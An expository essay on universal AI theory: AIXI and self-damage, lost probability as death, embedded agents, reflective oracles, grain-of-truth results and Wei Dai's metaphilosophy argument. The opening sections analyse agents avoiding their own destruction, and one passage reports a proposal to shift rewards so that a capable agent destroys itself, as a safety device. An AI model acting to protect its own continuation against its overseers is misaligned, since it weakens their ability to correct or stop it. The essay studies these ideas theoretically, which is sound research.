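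Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, developed the idea of learning from injuries into a more formal defence. He reports that Hutter always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself, arguing that humans believed in immaterial souls for much of history and mostly got along fine. Wyeth and Hutter eventually found that they disagreed because they had different versions of AIXI in mind. The usual definition specifies what AIXI does after a history of its own choices, but not what it does after someone has interfered with those choices.

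Suppose AIXI chooses to move its arm left, but an electrode in its computer changes the command to "right". On the natural extension of AIXI's definition, its record shows the action "right", followed by a picture of the arm moving right. Nothing in this record is odd, so AIXI learns nothing about the electrode from it. Wyeth compares this to taking over a game from a friend who has been playing badly.

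In Wyeth's alternative, AIXI ignores the recorded actions and works out from its observations what it would have chosen at each step. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the percepts, the reconstructed action at step t is

a*ₜ = AIXI(a*₁e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁).

The reconstructed action is "left", but the picture shows the arm moving right. Programs in which current through that chip reverses the arm now predict better than programs in which it doesn't. After many harmless experiments like this, AIXI should give a high weight to programs in which damage to the computer disrupts its actions. Those programs would probably predict that destroying the computer disrupts its actions permanently, and might predict that it ends its reward, because a program that made an exception for anvils would have to be longer.

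Wyeth proves part of this. For any computable tampering, the reconstructing agent whose actions are tampered with earns the same expected reward as an untouched AIXI in a world whose rules include the tampering. The step from small injuries to the anvil is an informal argument about program lengths, and it also requires engineers to carry out the experiments before giving the robot anything heavy.

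One critic answered Hutter's comparison with human dualists by noting that people who can't feel pain injure themselves badly, so human caution may come from an inborn punishment signal instead of from understanding one's own body. Wyeth agreed that such a signal would be sensible and noted that AIXI's designers could provide one through its reward.

Wyeth's defence makes the anvil experiment much less likely but doesn't remove the boundary. The agent acts as if its choices depend on its hardware, although none of its hypotheses includes this dependence. Wyeth concedes that the agent may learn about its own hardware only from interference, and never just by noticing that computers exist. He also couldn't prove that an approximation of the agent would seek more computing power, and a commenter suggested that it might find improvements harder to foresee than damage. Wyeth still thinks critics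 have overstated AIXI's philosophical problems and that theories of embedded agents should start from it.

### Lost probability as the chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AIXI already estimates its chance of dying. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. If an environment gives the possible next percepts a total probability of 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the chance of death at that step. AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so it usually has some missing probability.

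They prove that this affects a reward-maximising agent in the same way as adding a "death state" that it can never leave, where every reward is 0. The reward is 0 because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the expected total. Shifting the scale of the rewards therefore has an odd consequence.

Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill it, or stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.6 at every step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jumping brings 0, so the agent stays. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0 and staying brings −0.4 at every step. Jumping still brings 0, so the agent jumps. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting a constant from every reward would never change the agent's choice. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using such a shift as a safety device, by designing an agent that would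 destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, though they admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI goes on surviving, its estimated chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. For example, if one environment kills the agent with probability 1/2 at each step and another is safe but otherwise identical, each step the agent survives halves the odds of the dangerous environment against the safe one. After ten steps, the odds have fallen by a factor of 1,024. The agent's death is the only event that could favour the dangerous environment, and the agent can't learn from it.

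AIXI doesn't have to conclude that it is immortal. If it never jumps off the cliff, its survival is no evidence about whether jumping is dangerous, and it may keep a high estimate of the danger forever. But that estimate has to come from its prior or from related experience, and the theorems don't show that AIXI starts with a high estimate of the danger from anvils.

Sterkenburg doubts that lost probability should have this meaning. Defenders call universal induction general because they can encode any prediction problem as a string of bits. If so, they could also encode the end of the world, for instance as a 0 that repeats forever, without using missing probability. Allowing the string to stop also changes the original task, in which there is always another bit to predict. The equivalence proved by Martin and colleagues supports his point, since their death state represents the same thing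 with ordinary probabilities. Much of the lost probability also has nothing to do with danger. In the alien box case, for example, the program that waits forever for a halting program that doesn't exist loses probability without simulating anything that could hurt the predictor.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next as to treat it as death. They calculate expected utility with Choquet integrals, a tool for probabilities that are only partly specified. In a simple case, this means giving the missing probability to the worst outcome. Suppose an action leads to a payoff of 1 with probability 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. If the missing part means death with a payoff of 0, the action is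 worth 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62. If it means ignorance between the two outcomes, the action is worth 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Under the second reading, subtracting 1 from every payoff also subtracts 1 from the value of every action, so the change no longer makes the agent seek out cliffs. But the calculation also leaves out the chance of death, unless the designer adds death as an outcome. The same prior can therefore lead to different actions under the two readings, and it gives no reason to choose one reading over the other.

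### Putting the agent inside the world

The most direct way to remove the boundary is to let the universal prior predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the alternating sequence of actions and percepts as one string.

One test of joint AIXI uses about the simplest environment possible, where each percept copies the action just before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor has a short program for this environment, so its total loss is limited. Joint AIXI does learn every deterministic computable environment if it rescales its probabilities at each step to replace the missing probability. An adversary chooses the bad sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions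 itself.

In 2015 Nate Soares, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to state what a full solution would have to do. His paper *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* describes two problems. In the problem of induction, an agent uses its sensory data to infer the universe that contains and computes the agent. In the problem of interaction, the agent has to achieve complex goals in that universe.

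Solomonoff and Hutter clearly defined both problems for an agent outside the world, scoring it by its probabilities or its rewards. Defining them for an agent inside the world requires a set of possible universes, a way to find the agent in each, and a score that still makes sense if the universe alters the agent halfway through. Soares discussed attempts to supply these and their difficulties, but did not offer a finished definition.

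In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical framework called space-time embedded intelligence. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* presents it as a response to AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, which include that the agent has perfect memory and cannot modify itself. In the framework's most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world.

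*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets out the definition. At each step the environment produces the agent's next version, π, which may differ from the last one in its program or its hardware. The environment is a probability distribution ρ over the next version, given all the earlier ones. A utility function u scores the history of versions, and a discount γ gives less weight to later steps. The value of a history is then

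V(π₁…πₜ) = the sum over πₜ₊₁ of ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) × [γₜ₊₁u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)].

The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long. The formula has no separate inputs and outputs, because anything the agent observes is already a change in its own bits.

The anvil's fall is now an ordinary event that turns the next version of the agent into scrap. Suppose the utility u is 1 at each step where the agent works and 0 where it is scrap, and the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program that drops the anvil at once has a value of 0. One that leaves it on a shaky shelf, where it has a 10 per cent chance of falling at each step, has a value of about 0.82. One that spends the first step moving the computer, which cuts the risk to 1 per cent at each later step, has a value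 of about 0.89. A program that improved its own code would also gain value if the new code led to more utility.

But someone has to supply ρ, and Orseau and Ring's framework has no counterpart to the universal prior. They wrote that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in. The formula also evaluates a program from outside, before it runs, so it doesn't specify how the program itself should reason. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions tells us much about intelligence.

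### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2021 post by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is an attempt to give the reasoner a prior as well. It builds on their earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the earlier theory was for situations where one can't assume the agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

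An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action that does best under the least favourable distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. "Every second bit is 0" can be a complete hypothesis, even if no program could produce the other bits. This is useful for an agent smaller than its world, which can't model everything exactly.

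The physicalist theory adds beliefs about mathematics. The agent's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs, including outputs the agent doesn't know. A construction called the bridge transform determines from such a hypothesis which programs the universe must be running. Roughly, the universe must be running a program if a different output from that program would require a different physical state.

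Suppose you don't know the thousandth digit of π, and a calculator is about to show it. You expect the display to show 3 if the digit is 3, and 8 if it is 8. The calculator's state depends on the digit, so it counts as running the computation. A rock would look the same whatever the digit was, so nothing about it shows that it is running the computation.

The agent can apply this test to its own program. While the robot's computer works, the arm's position depends on what the program outputs for the latest picture. After the anvil falls, the arm would lie in the same place whatever the output was, so nothing in the room now guarantees that the program runs on new inputs. The agent can represent this without an input tape or a separate rule linking chips to experiences. Its goals refer to which programs run and what they output, rather than to a reward signal.

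Under the theory, an agent can establish that a universe runs a certain program, but it can never rule out that the universe runs others too. An agent that plans for the worst case would have to assume that any program it disliked was running no matter what it did, so it could never act to prevent one. Its goals therefore can't count a program running as worse than it not running. Kosoy calls this the monotonicity principle. If lives are computations, it implies that no life can be so bad that it would be better for it not to happen, which most people would reject. Anyone who cares about something other than computations, such as the number of trees in a forest, would also have to restate that goal in terms of programs.

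The theory still has no practical algorithm. Researchers who work on AIXI haven't settled how the theory compares with their own repairs to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter mention it only as a more extreme departure from AIXI, outside their paper's scope.

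## Two equal predictors that must predict each other

Each of the universal predictor's hypotheses is a program that could be generating its data. No program can carry out the predictor's own calculations, so none of its hypotheses includes a second universal predictor. This is a problem when two universal predictors play a game, because each one's best move depends on what the other will do.

### Matching pennies

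In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the switcher wins a dollar if they differ. The players repeat the game over many rounds and see each other's choices.

Suppose both players are copies of AIXI. Each gives a weight to every program that could be choosing the other's coins, uses those weights to forecast the next choice, and makes the best reply. Both expect a computable opponent, but AIXI is uncomputable. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI can't accurately model a game against another AIXI.

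Levin's wider class of hypotheses doesn't help. It includes the universal prior M, so a player could expect an opponent who draws coins at random with M's probabilities. But AIXI chooses the action with the higher expected reward instead of drawing one at random from its beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes AIXI harder to compute than anything in its own hypothesis class.

The theorem that the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones assumes a computable source, so it no longer applies. The log-loss bound also fails for the most useful comparison, with a forecaster who knew exactly how the opponent chooses, because that forecaster would have a weight of zero in the mixture and a bound of −log 0 is infinite. The bound still holds against computable forecasters, so each player's total log loss is at most 12 bits more than a coin-guesser's, however long the game lasts. But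 as in Dai's contradicting sequence, a player can forecast almost as well as a coin-guesser and still lose every round.

Adding the opponent to the hypothesis class isn't enough to solve this. Suppose both players could forecast each other's next coin with certainty. If the switcher plans to play heads, the matcher plays heads too. The switcher foresees this and plays tails, so the matcher's forecast was wrong. In this game, two players who never act at random can't both be right about each other, whatever hypotheses they start with.

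*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same problem for two ordinary programs that have unlimited time and access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the matcher's program simulates the switcher's, which simulates the matcher's, and neither ever finishes. Giving both programs a halting oracle doesn't help, because the oracle lets a program predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that also consult the oracle.

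Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players choose at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. If the matcher favoured heads, the switcher would do better by always playing tails.

This does not explain how players who start out ignorant of each other would reach an equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock, paper, scissors player who has seen her opponent choose "rock" most of the time. She will naturally choose "paper", although in equilibrium she would choose at random.

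### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually learn to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium if they know their own payoffs, always choose the best reply to their beliefs, and have priors that contain a grain of truth. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

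The condition is hard to meet because the other players are choosing best replies too. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains a best reply for a player who spreads her beliefs over the class. Each player can then use a strategy that the others consider possible.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in a single round each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose the class contains only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where t can be any round or never. A player facing such an opponent should cooperate until she thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect soon,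 and then defect forever. This strategy is also in the class, so the class has the property.

Adding a single strategy to the class can leave a player's best reply outside it. Suppose the added strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player facing tit for tat can sometimes do better by cooperating after it defects, because it will then cooperate again. No strategy in the enlarged class responds to an opponent's defection by cooperating, so the class may not contain the player's best reply.

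The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it has too many members for a prior to give each a positive weight. A prior can give positive weight to every computable strategy, but the best reply to a mixture of them all is uncomputable and so lies outside the class. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Until 2015, researchers had found only small classes that met both requirements.

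### An agent outside its own hypothesis class

An agent that treats its own choices as data has the same problem even without an opponent. Joint AIXI predicts both its actions and its percepts, but none of its hypotheses can carry out the calculation it uses to choose actions, so its hypothesis class does not include its own behaviour.

Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and lose weight only when they predict percepts badly. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also lose weight when they predict actions badly. Suppose two of them start with equal weights. One predicts a 90 per cent chance that the agent will press the left button rather than the right, and a prize whichever it presses. The other predicts a 10 per cent chance that it will press the left button, and no prize either way. Joint AIXI then expects the prize with 90 per cent probability if it presses left and 10 per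 cent if it presses right, although the choice of button doesn't affect the prize under either hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter call this a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action.

Joint AIXI's failure in the world that only copies its last action comes from an earlier result about pure prediction. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which arbitrary bits take the place of the actions and each bit is followed by a copy of itself. Any child would soon learn the pattern, the paper remarks, but on some of these sequences the universal predictor never fully learns it.

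The predictor has trouble with these sequences because it keeps losing probability, not because it keeps expecting the wrong bit. Again and again, programs with a substantial share of the weight stop producing output just where the repeated bit is due. If they hold a tenth of the weight each time, 50 such occasions multiply the probability of the correct percepts by 0.9^50, or about 0.005, and over an endless run this probability shrinks to zero. If lost probability means death, joint AIXI assigns a substantial probability to its imminent death infinitely many times.

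Lattimore and colleagues prove that the predictor's probability for the repeated bit does converge to 1 if the predictor is normalised, meaning that its probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1. The same holds for any other pattern if a program can always compute whether the pattern determines the next bit and, if so, what that bit is.

The proof considers programs that break the pattern. Stopping such a program at its first mistake turns it into a description of a finite string that ends there. This kind of description needs extra bits to specify where the string ends. A short program that prints zeros forever fits a string of a million zeros, but a program that prints a million zeros and then stops has to specify the number, which takes about 20 more bits. Every program that breaks the pattern at the nth bit needs extra bits in a similar way, and the number needed grows without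 limit as n grows.

Lattimore and colleagues learned the theorem about this drawback privately from four other mathematicians. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report that they couldn't find a public proof. They prove convergence by a different method, which also measures how fast the predictor learns. The error at each bit that the pattern fixes is the probability that the normalised predictor gives to the wrong value. They prove that the squares of these errors have a finite sum, so the errors approach zero. But their upper bound on the sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, and they don't know whether a better bound exists.

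They also prove that the plain sum of the errors has no constant bound, even if the right answer is always 0. The sum grows very slowly, at most roughly as the square of the logarithm of the number of bits. If the predictor takes the arbitrary bits as given, as AIXI does with its actions, the sum does have a constant bound. So the Cartesian boundary, despite its faults, gives AIXI a stronger guarantee than joint AIXI can have.

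The positive result is why normalised joint AIXI learns deterministic computable environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The negative result requires an adversary whose actions no program could generate, and joint AIXI might never choose such actions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the result holds for some versions of the universal prior and not for others.

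Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that would avoid the failure. It keeps the same hypotheses but scores each one only on how well it has predicted percepts. They show that this mixture dominates the one AIXI uses, so its total loss in the copying world is bounded.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano instead put the predictor and its world on the same level by giving both access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

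The obvious problem for such a device is a program that asks about itself. A program can do this because a standard technique lets it include a description of its own code. Suppose a program D asks the oracle whether D outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no".

An oracle that always gives the same answer about D is always wrong. If it instead answers "yes" with probability q, then D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q, and the oracle's rule determines what it should have answered.

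| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that D outputs 1 | Answer the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always "no" |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Always "yes" |
| 0 | 1 | Always "yes" |

Only the middle row is consistent. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, D outputs 1 with probability one half. This equals the number in the question, so the oracle may answer at random. If D had asked about one third instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" two thirds of the time.

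The diagonal arguments against earlier devices all require an answer that the program can reliably contradict. D can contradict each answer it receives, but the oracle only has to be correct about D's probabilities. When the oracle's answer is a fair coin flip, reversing it leaves D's probability at one half.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rule for every program at once. The rule allows many possible answers to questions about a program that never outputs anything, so the oracle's answers need not reveal which programs stop, as a halting oracle's would. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability measure is computable with a suitable reflective oracle. A predictor with the right oracle could therefore give positive weight to the alien box's full list of answers, although the definition doesn't require that oracle.

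### Choosing a coin with the oracle

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no". If action 0 has a utility of 0.8 and action 1 has 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers "no" and the agent takes action 0, the better action. If the utilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then equally good.

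In matching pennies, let t be the probability that the matcher plays heads and s the probability that the switcher does. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the matcher's expected utility is s for heads and 1 − s for tails, so the matcher's program E outputs 1 with probability s. The matcher in effect asks whether s is above one half, and by the same calculation the switcher asks whether 1 − t is above one half.

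If s were above one half, the matcher would always play heads, so t would be 1. The switcher would then always play tails, so s would be 0, which contradicts the assumption. Any other case where s or t differs from one half fails in the same way. Both must therefore be one half, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose like this always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. Their agents don't need a list of players, because the program that describes the world includes the opponent, just as it would include a rock. The oracle determines which equilibrium occurs. If two drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road, both keep left under one reflective oracle and right under another. If they consulted different oracles, they could choose different sides and crash.

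### Reflective AIXI and the grain-of-truth theorem

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor defined reflective AIXI in 2015, extending this from single decisions to an agent that learns. The agent's hypotheses are programs with access to the reflective oracle. The agent uses the same oracle, so these programs can carry out its calculations. It can therefore consider worlds that contain other reasoners as powerful as itself.

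Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that this solves the grain-of-truth problem. Their class contains every environment that some program with the oracle can produce, including all computable ones. If a program sometimes fails to produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible outputs, so the probabilities always sum to one. A program with the oracle can also compute a weighted mixture of the whole class, so the mixture belongs to the class and dominates every member.

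The best reply to the mixture belongs there too. Without an oracle, ties are the main obstacle to computing it. A program can estimate the values of two actions more and more precisely, but if the values are equal, it may run forever without selecting an action. The oracle always returns an answer, and when the values are equal, either action will do.

Leike and colleagues also show that a grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Suppose the switcher always plays heads, and the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails. The matcher wins two rounds in three, and either player could win every round by changing strategy. But each has a dogmatic prior, under which any change of strategy will probably lead to a reward of 0 forever. Neither player ever takes the risk, so neither discovers that the belief is false. They therefore never approach an equilibrium,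 even though their priors give positive weight to the truth.

The remedy is to explore. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this in an unknown computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best reply tends to 1. The players may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

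No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues found one that a program can approximate in the limit. The program lists all possible questions. At stage k, it searches through tables that give the oracle's chance of answering "yes" to each of the first k questions, in steps of 2^−k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table whenever one of them consults the oracle, and discards the table if their outputs already contradict it. It then extends a surviving table to stage k + 1, or backs up if it can't. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the program backs up to any given stage only finitely often. The tables therefore settle on a reflective oracle, although nobody watching can tell when an entry has changed for the last time.

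### What the 2025 proof adds

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say it didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give a solution for players who know the game and make the best reply to their beliefs, without Thompson sampling. In any computable repeated game, such players come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know that their opponents reason the same way. In matching pennies, if the players care almost entirely about the current round, both end up choosing heads about half the time.

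Several theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet a certain list of conditions, one of which is roughly that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class. The counterpart must always choose an action that the random strategy takes with more than some fixed probability. The reflective class breaks this condition. In round t, one of its members does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the tth program on a list of all programs. Any deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, say at number n, so in round n it chooses an action that this member never takes.

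Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that if a small random real number is added to each payoff in matching pennies, heads and tails will almost never have exactly equal values for a player. Rational players then never choose at random, so they can't both learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection logically, but it also shows how much the theorem depends on exact ties.

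The theorem also assumes that all players consult the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural when an agent uses the oracle to predict itself.

### Planning by self-prediction

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own future behaviour. AIXI chooses an action by working out the best plan for everything that follows. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future actions, using a mixture of policies that it updates on its past actions, and chooses the action that leads to the most reward if it then behaves as predicted. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan somewhat like this, since we make plans without knowing whether we will follow them.

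Catt and colleagues argued in 2023 that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI, but their argument assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers possible. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, with the agent's future self as the other player. Catt and colleagues didn't provide a class of policies that satisfies this assumption, but Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form one.

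Another gap concerns the agent's beliefs about what it would do in situations it avoids. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to a button that gives a reward of 10. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 5 per cent chance to pressing the button, it values the second door at 0.5 and takes the first. It would press the button if it got there, but it never takes the second door, so it never corrects that estimate. The 2023 argument requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this for any choice of policies and environments.

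*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) replaces these assumptions with exploration. The modified agent usually takes the action it thinks best, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. With two actions and τ = 0.1, it takes its preferred action 95 per cent of the time. Sooner or later it opens the second door, presses the button and learns that it is the kind of agent that does so. The paper proves that this agent's performance eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible, but the agent never stops taking some actions at random.

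### Cooperating with a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) combines reflective oracles with the idea behind joint AIXI. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself and everyone it deals with, so its own actions can be evidence about what others will do.

This changes the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma between similar agents. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that thinks its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9 expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7.

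The agents of *Reflective Oracles* would defect, even against exact copies of themselves, because they follow causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. On this view, an agent can't affect its copy's choice, and it gains by defecting whatever the copy does. The two kinds of agent can use the same sort of oracle and agree about how similar they are, yet still act differently, because the oracle makes mutual prediction consistent but doesn't determine what an agent should do with its predictions.

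Meulemans and colleagues argue that the universal prior leads agents to expect such similarities. Describing a universe's two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, since the second copy can reuse the first's description. Describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. They prove that, under a prior of this kind, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment. The theorem doesn't quantify that information, and a slight connection wouldn't make cooperation worthwhile.

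In their main convergence theorem, Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if the grain-of-truth condition holds. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely other agents' choices are tied to its own. The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents reach an embedded equilibrium, which requires best replies given how similar the agents really are. Meulemans and colleagues again need a reflective oracle to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition with a class that includes all computable universes.

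### Agents with limited time

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, partly because a program can approximate it in the limit, which isn't possible for AIXI as usually defined. They say its main limitation is that it has unlimited computing power, as all of these agents do. Like AIXI, it would gain nothing from a faster processor, so the theory doesn't explain how a real agent should weigh an improvement to its own hardware or code.

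The theorems also don't show how two real machines should play matching pennies. Each machine would have to stop searching for a reflective oracle at some point and use the table it had. If they stopped at different points, their tables might differ, and the assumption of a shared oracle would fail. If they agreed on a stopping point, an ordinary program could compute the table. A third player with more time could then compute the same table, work out each machine's chance of playing heads, and profit whenever that chance differed from one half.

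## Wei Dai's argument that a wrong prior calls for a theory of philosophy

People found the faults in universal induction by thinking about the theory from outside. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai thought a machine built on the theory couldn't have found them, and he drew a conclusion from this about how to build AI.

Dai was writing about "Friendly AI", meaning a powerful AI that reliably does what is good for people. He thought its designers would have to do one of two things within a few decades. They could solve most of the open problems in philosophy and build in the answers, or they could work out what philosophy is and how people do it (metaphilosophy) and program the AI to do philosophy itself. Dai wasn't optimistic about either, but he thought metaphilosophy looked slightly easier, or at least that fewer people had tried it.

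The argument has five steps:

1. People have discovered that the universal prior is wrong or incomplete.
2. A machine that maximises expected utility under that prior could never discover this, however intelligent it was in other respects.
3. People therefore have an ability that such a machine lacks, which Dai calls the ability to do philosophy.
4. A powerful AI will have to act on philosophical questions that nobody has settled, so it needs this ability too.
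5. Its designers can't deliberately build the ability in unless they have an account of what it is.

### Whether people found a mistake

Dai cites the history of probability and decision theory as evidence that philosophy makes progress. People started with no concept of probability, then studied gambles and expected value, and later developed subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal prior. Finally, some realised that Bayesian updating and the universal prior were probably wrong or incomplete.

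Several commenters replied that mathematics deserves the credit for these successes. Dai answered that someone first has to turn a vague question into a mathematical one, and that this is philosophical work. He also claimed that almost all professional philosophers accept Bayesian updating and expected utility. One commenter guessed from experience that 80 per cent of them weren't familiar with either idea. A philosophy graduate student reported that most specialists in the theory of knowledge accept probabilities for beliefs, but many doubt that this helps with their own questions. So the agreement seems to be mostly among specialists, and far fewer people have considered whether the universal prior is wrong.

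Dai's main reason for thinking the universal prior wrong is the alien box, which people might come to accept as a halting oracle. One commenter asked if he had any reason besides intuition to trust the people over the prior. Another suggested that the people in the story are bad philosophers. Dai could point to the busy beaver game, where the universal predictor seems to lose bets that a person would win. A critic wondered whether this proves anything, since making money may not have been the machine's goal. The reply was that a machine that loses because it predicts the wrong sequence is still irrational. But the universal predictor's forecasts in that game are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, so the example is better evidence that the prior is incomplete than that it is wrong.

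Dai also claimed that if the prior is wrong, this must be an objective truth that doesn't depend on how human minds work. In ethics, he thought, objective truth either doesn't exist or is much harder to find. Yet in the comments he considered whether asking "what is the right prior?" is more like asking for the right decision theory or the right utility function. He leaned towards the utility function, but was highly uncertain. If the prior is like a utility function, a machine with the universal prior may have made no mistake, and its values would just differ from ours about which possible worlds matter.

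### What the machine could notice

In the discussion, Yudkowsky repeated his defence that "the human is in there somewhere," meaning that the mixture already covers any person whose brain is computable.

One commenter used this to argue that the machine can come to believe in an oracle. A person's brain runs a computable algorithm, and she can become convinced that the box is an oracle. The machine gives her algorithm some weight, and if her algorithm predicts the data better than the others, it gains weight until the machine reaches her conclusion. A critic objected that the machine might correctly predict that she will call the box an oracle and still consider her mistaken.

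The two commenters had different kinds of program in mind. One kind simulates a world that contains the woman and predicts the words she will speak. The other uses her way of reasoning to forecast the machine's own data. If the second kind gains most of the weight in the mixture, the machine's forecasts match hers. The mixture still cannot represent her belief about programs that nobody will ever check.

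Another group of commenters argued that priors hardly matter because experience soon outweighs them. They added that the machine can never observe anything to which it gave probability zero. One reply was that ruling nothing out isn't enough for learning. A prior that gives each string of N bits a probability of 2^−N doesn't rule out any finite string, but it predicts every next bit with a probability of one half, whatever came before. One of Dai's supporters had written that a machine with the universal prior would be stuck forever if the universe were uncomputable, but he later withdrew the claim. He had overlooked that the prior covers programs that generate sensory data, which needn't be models of the whole universe.

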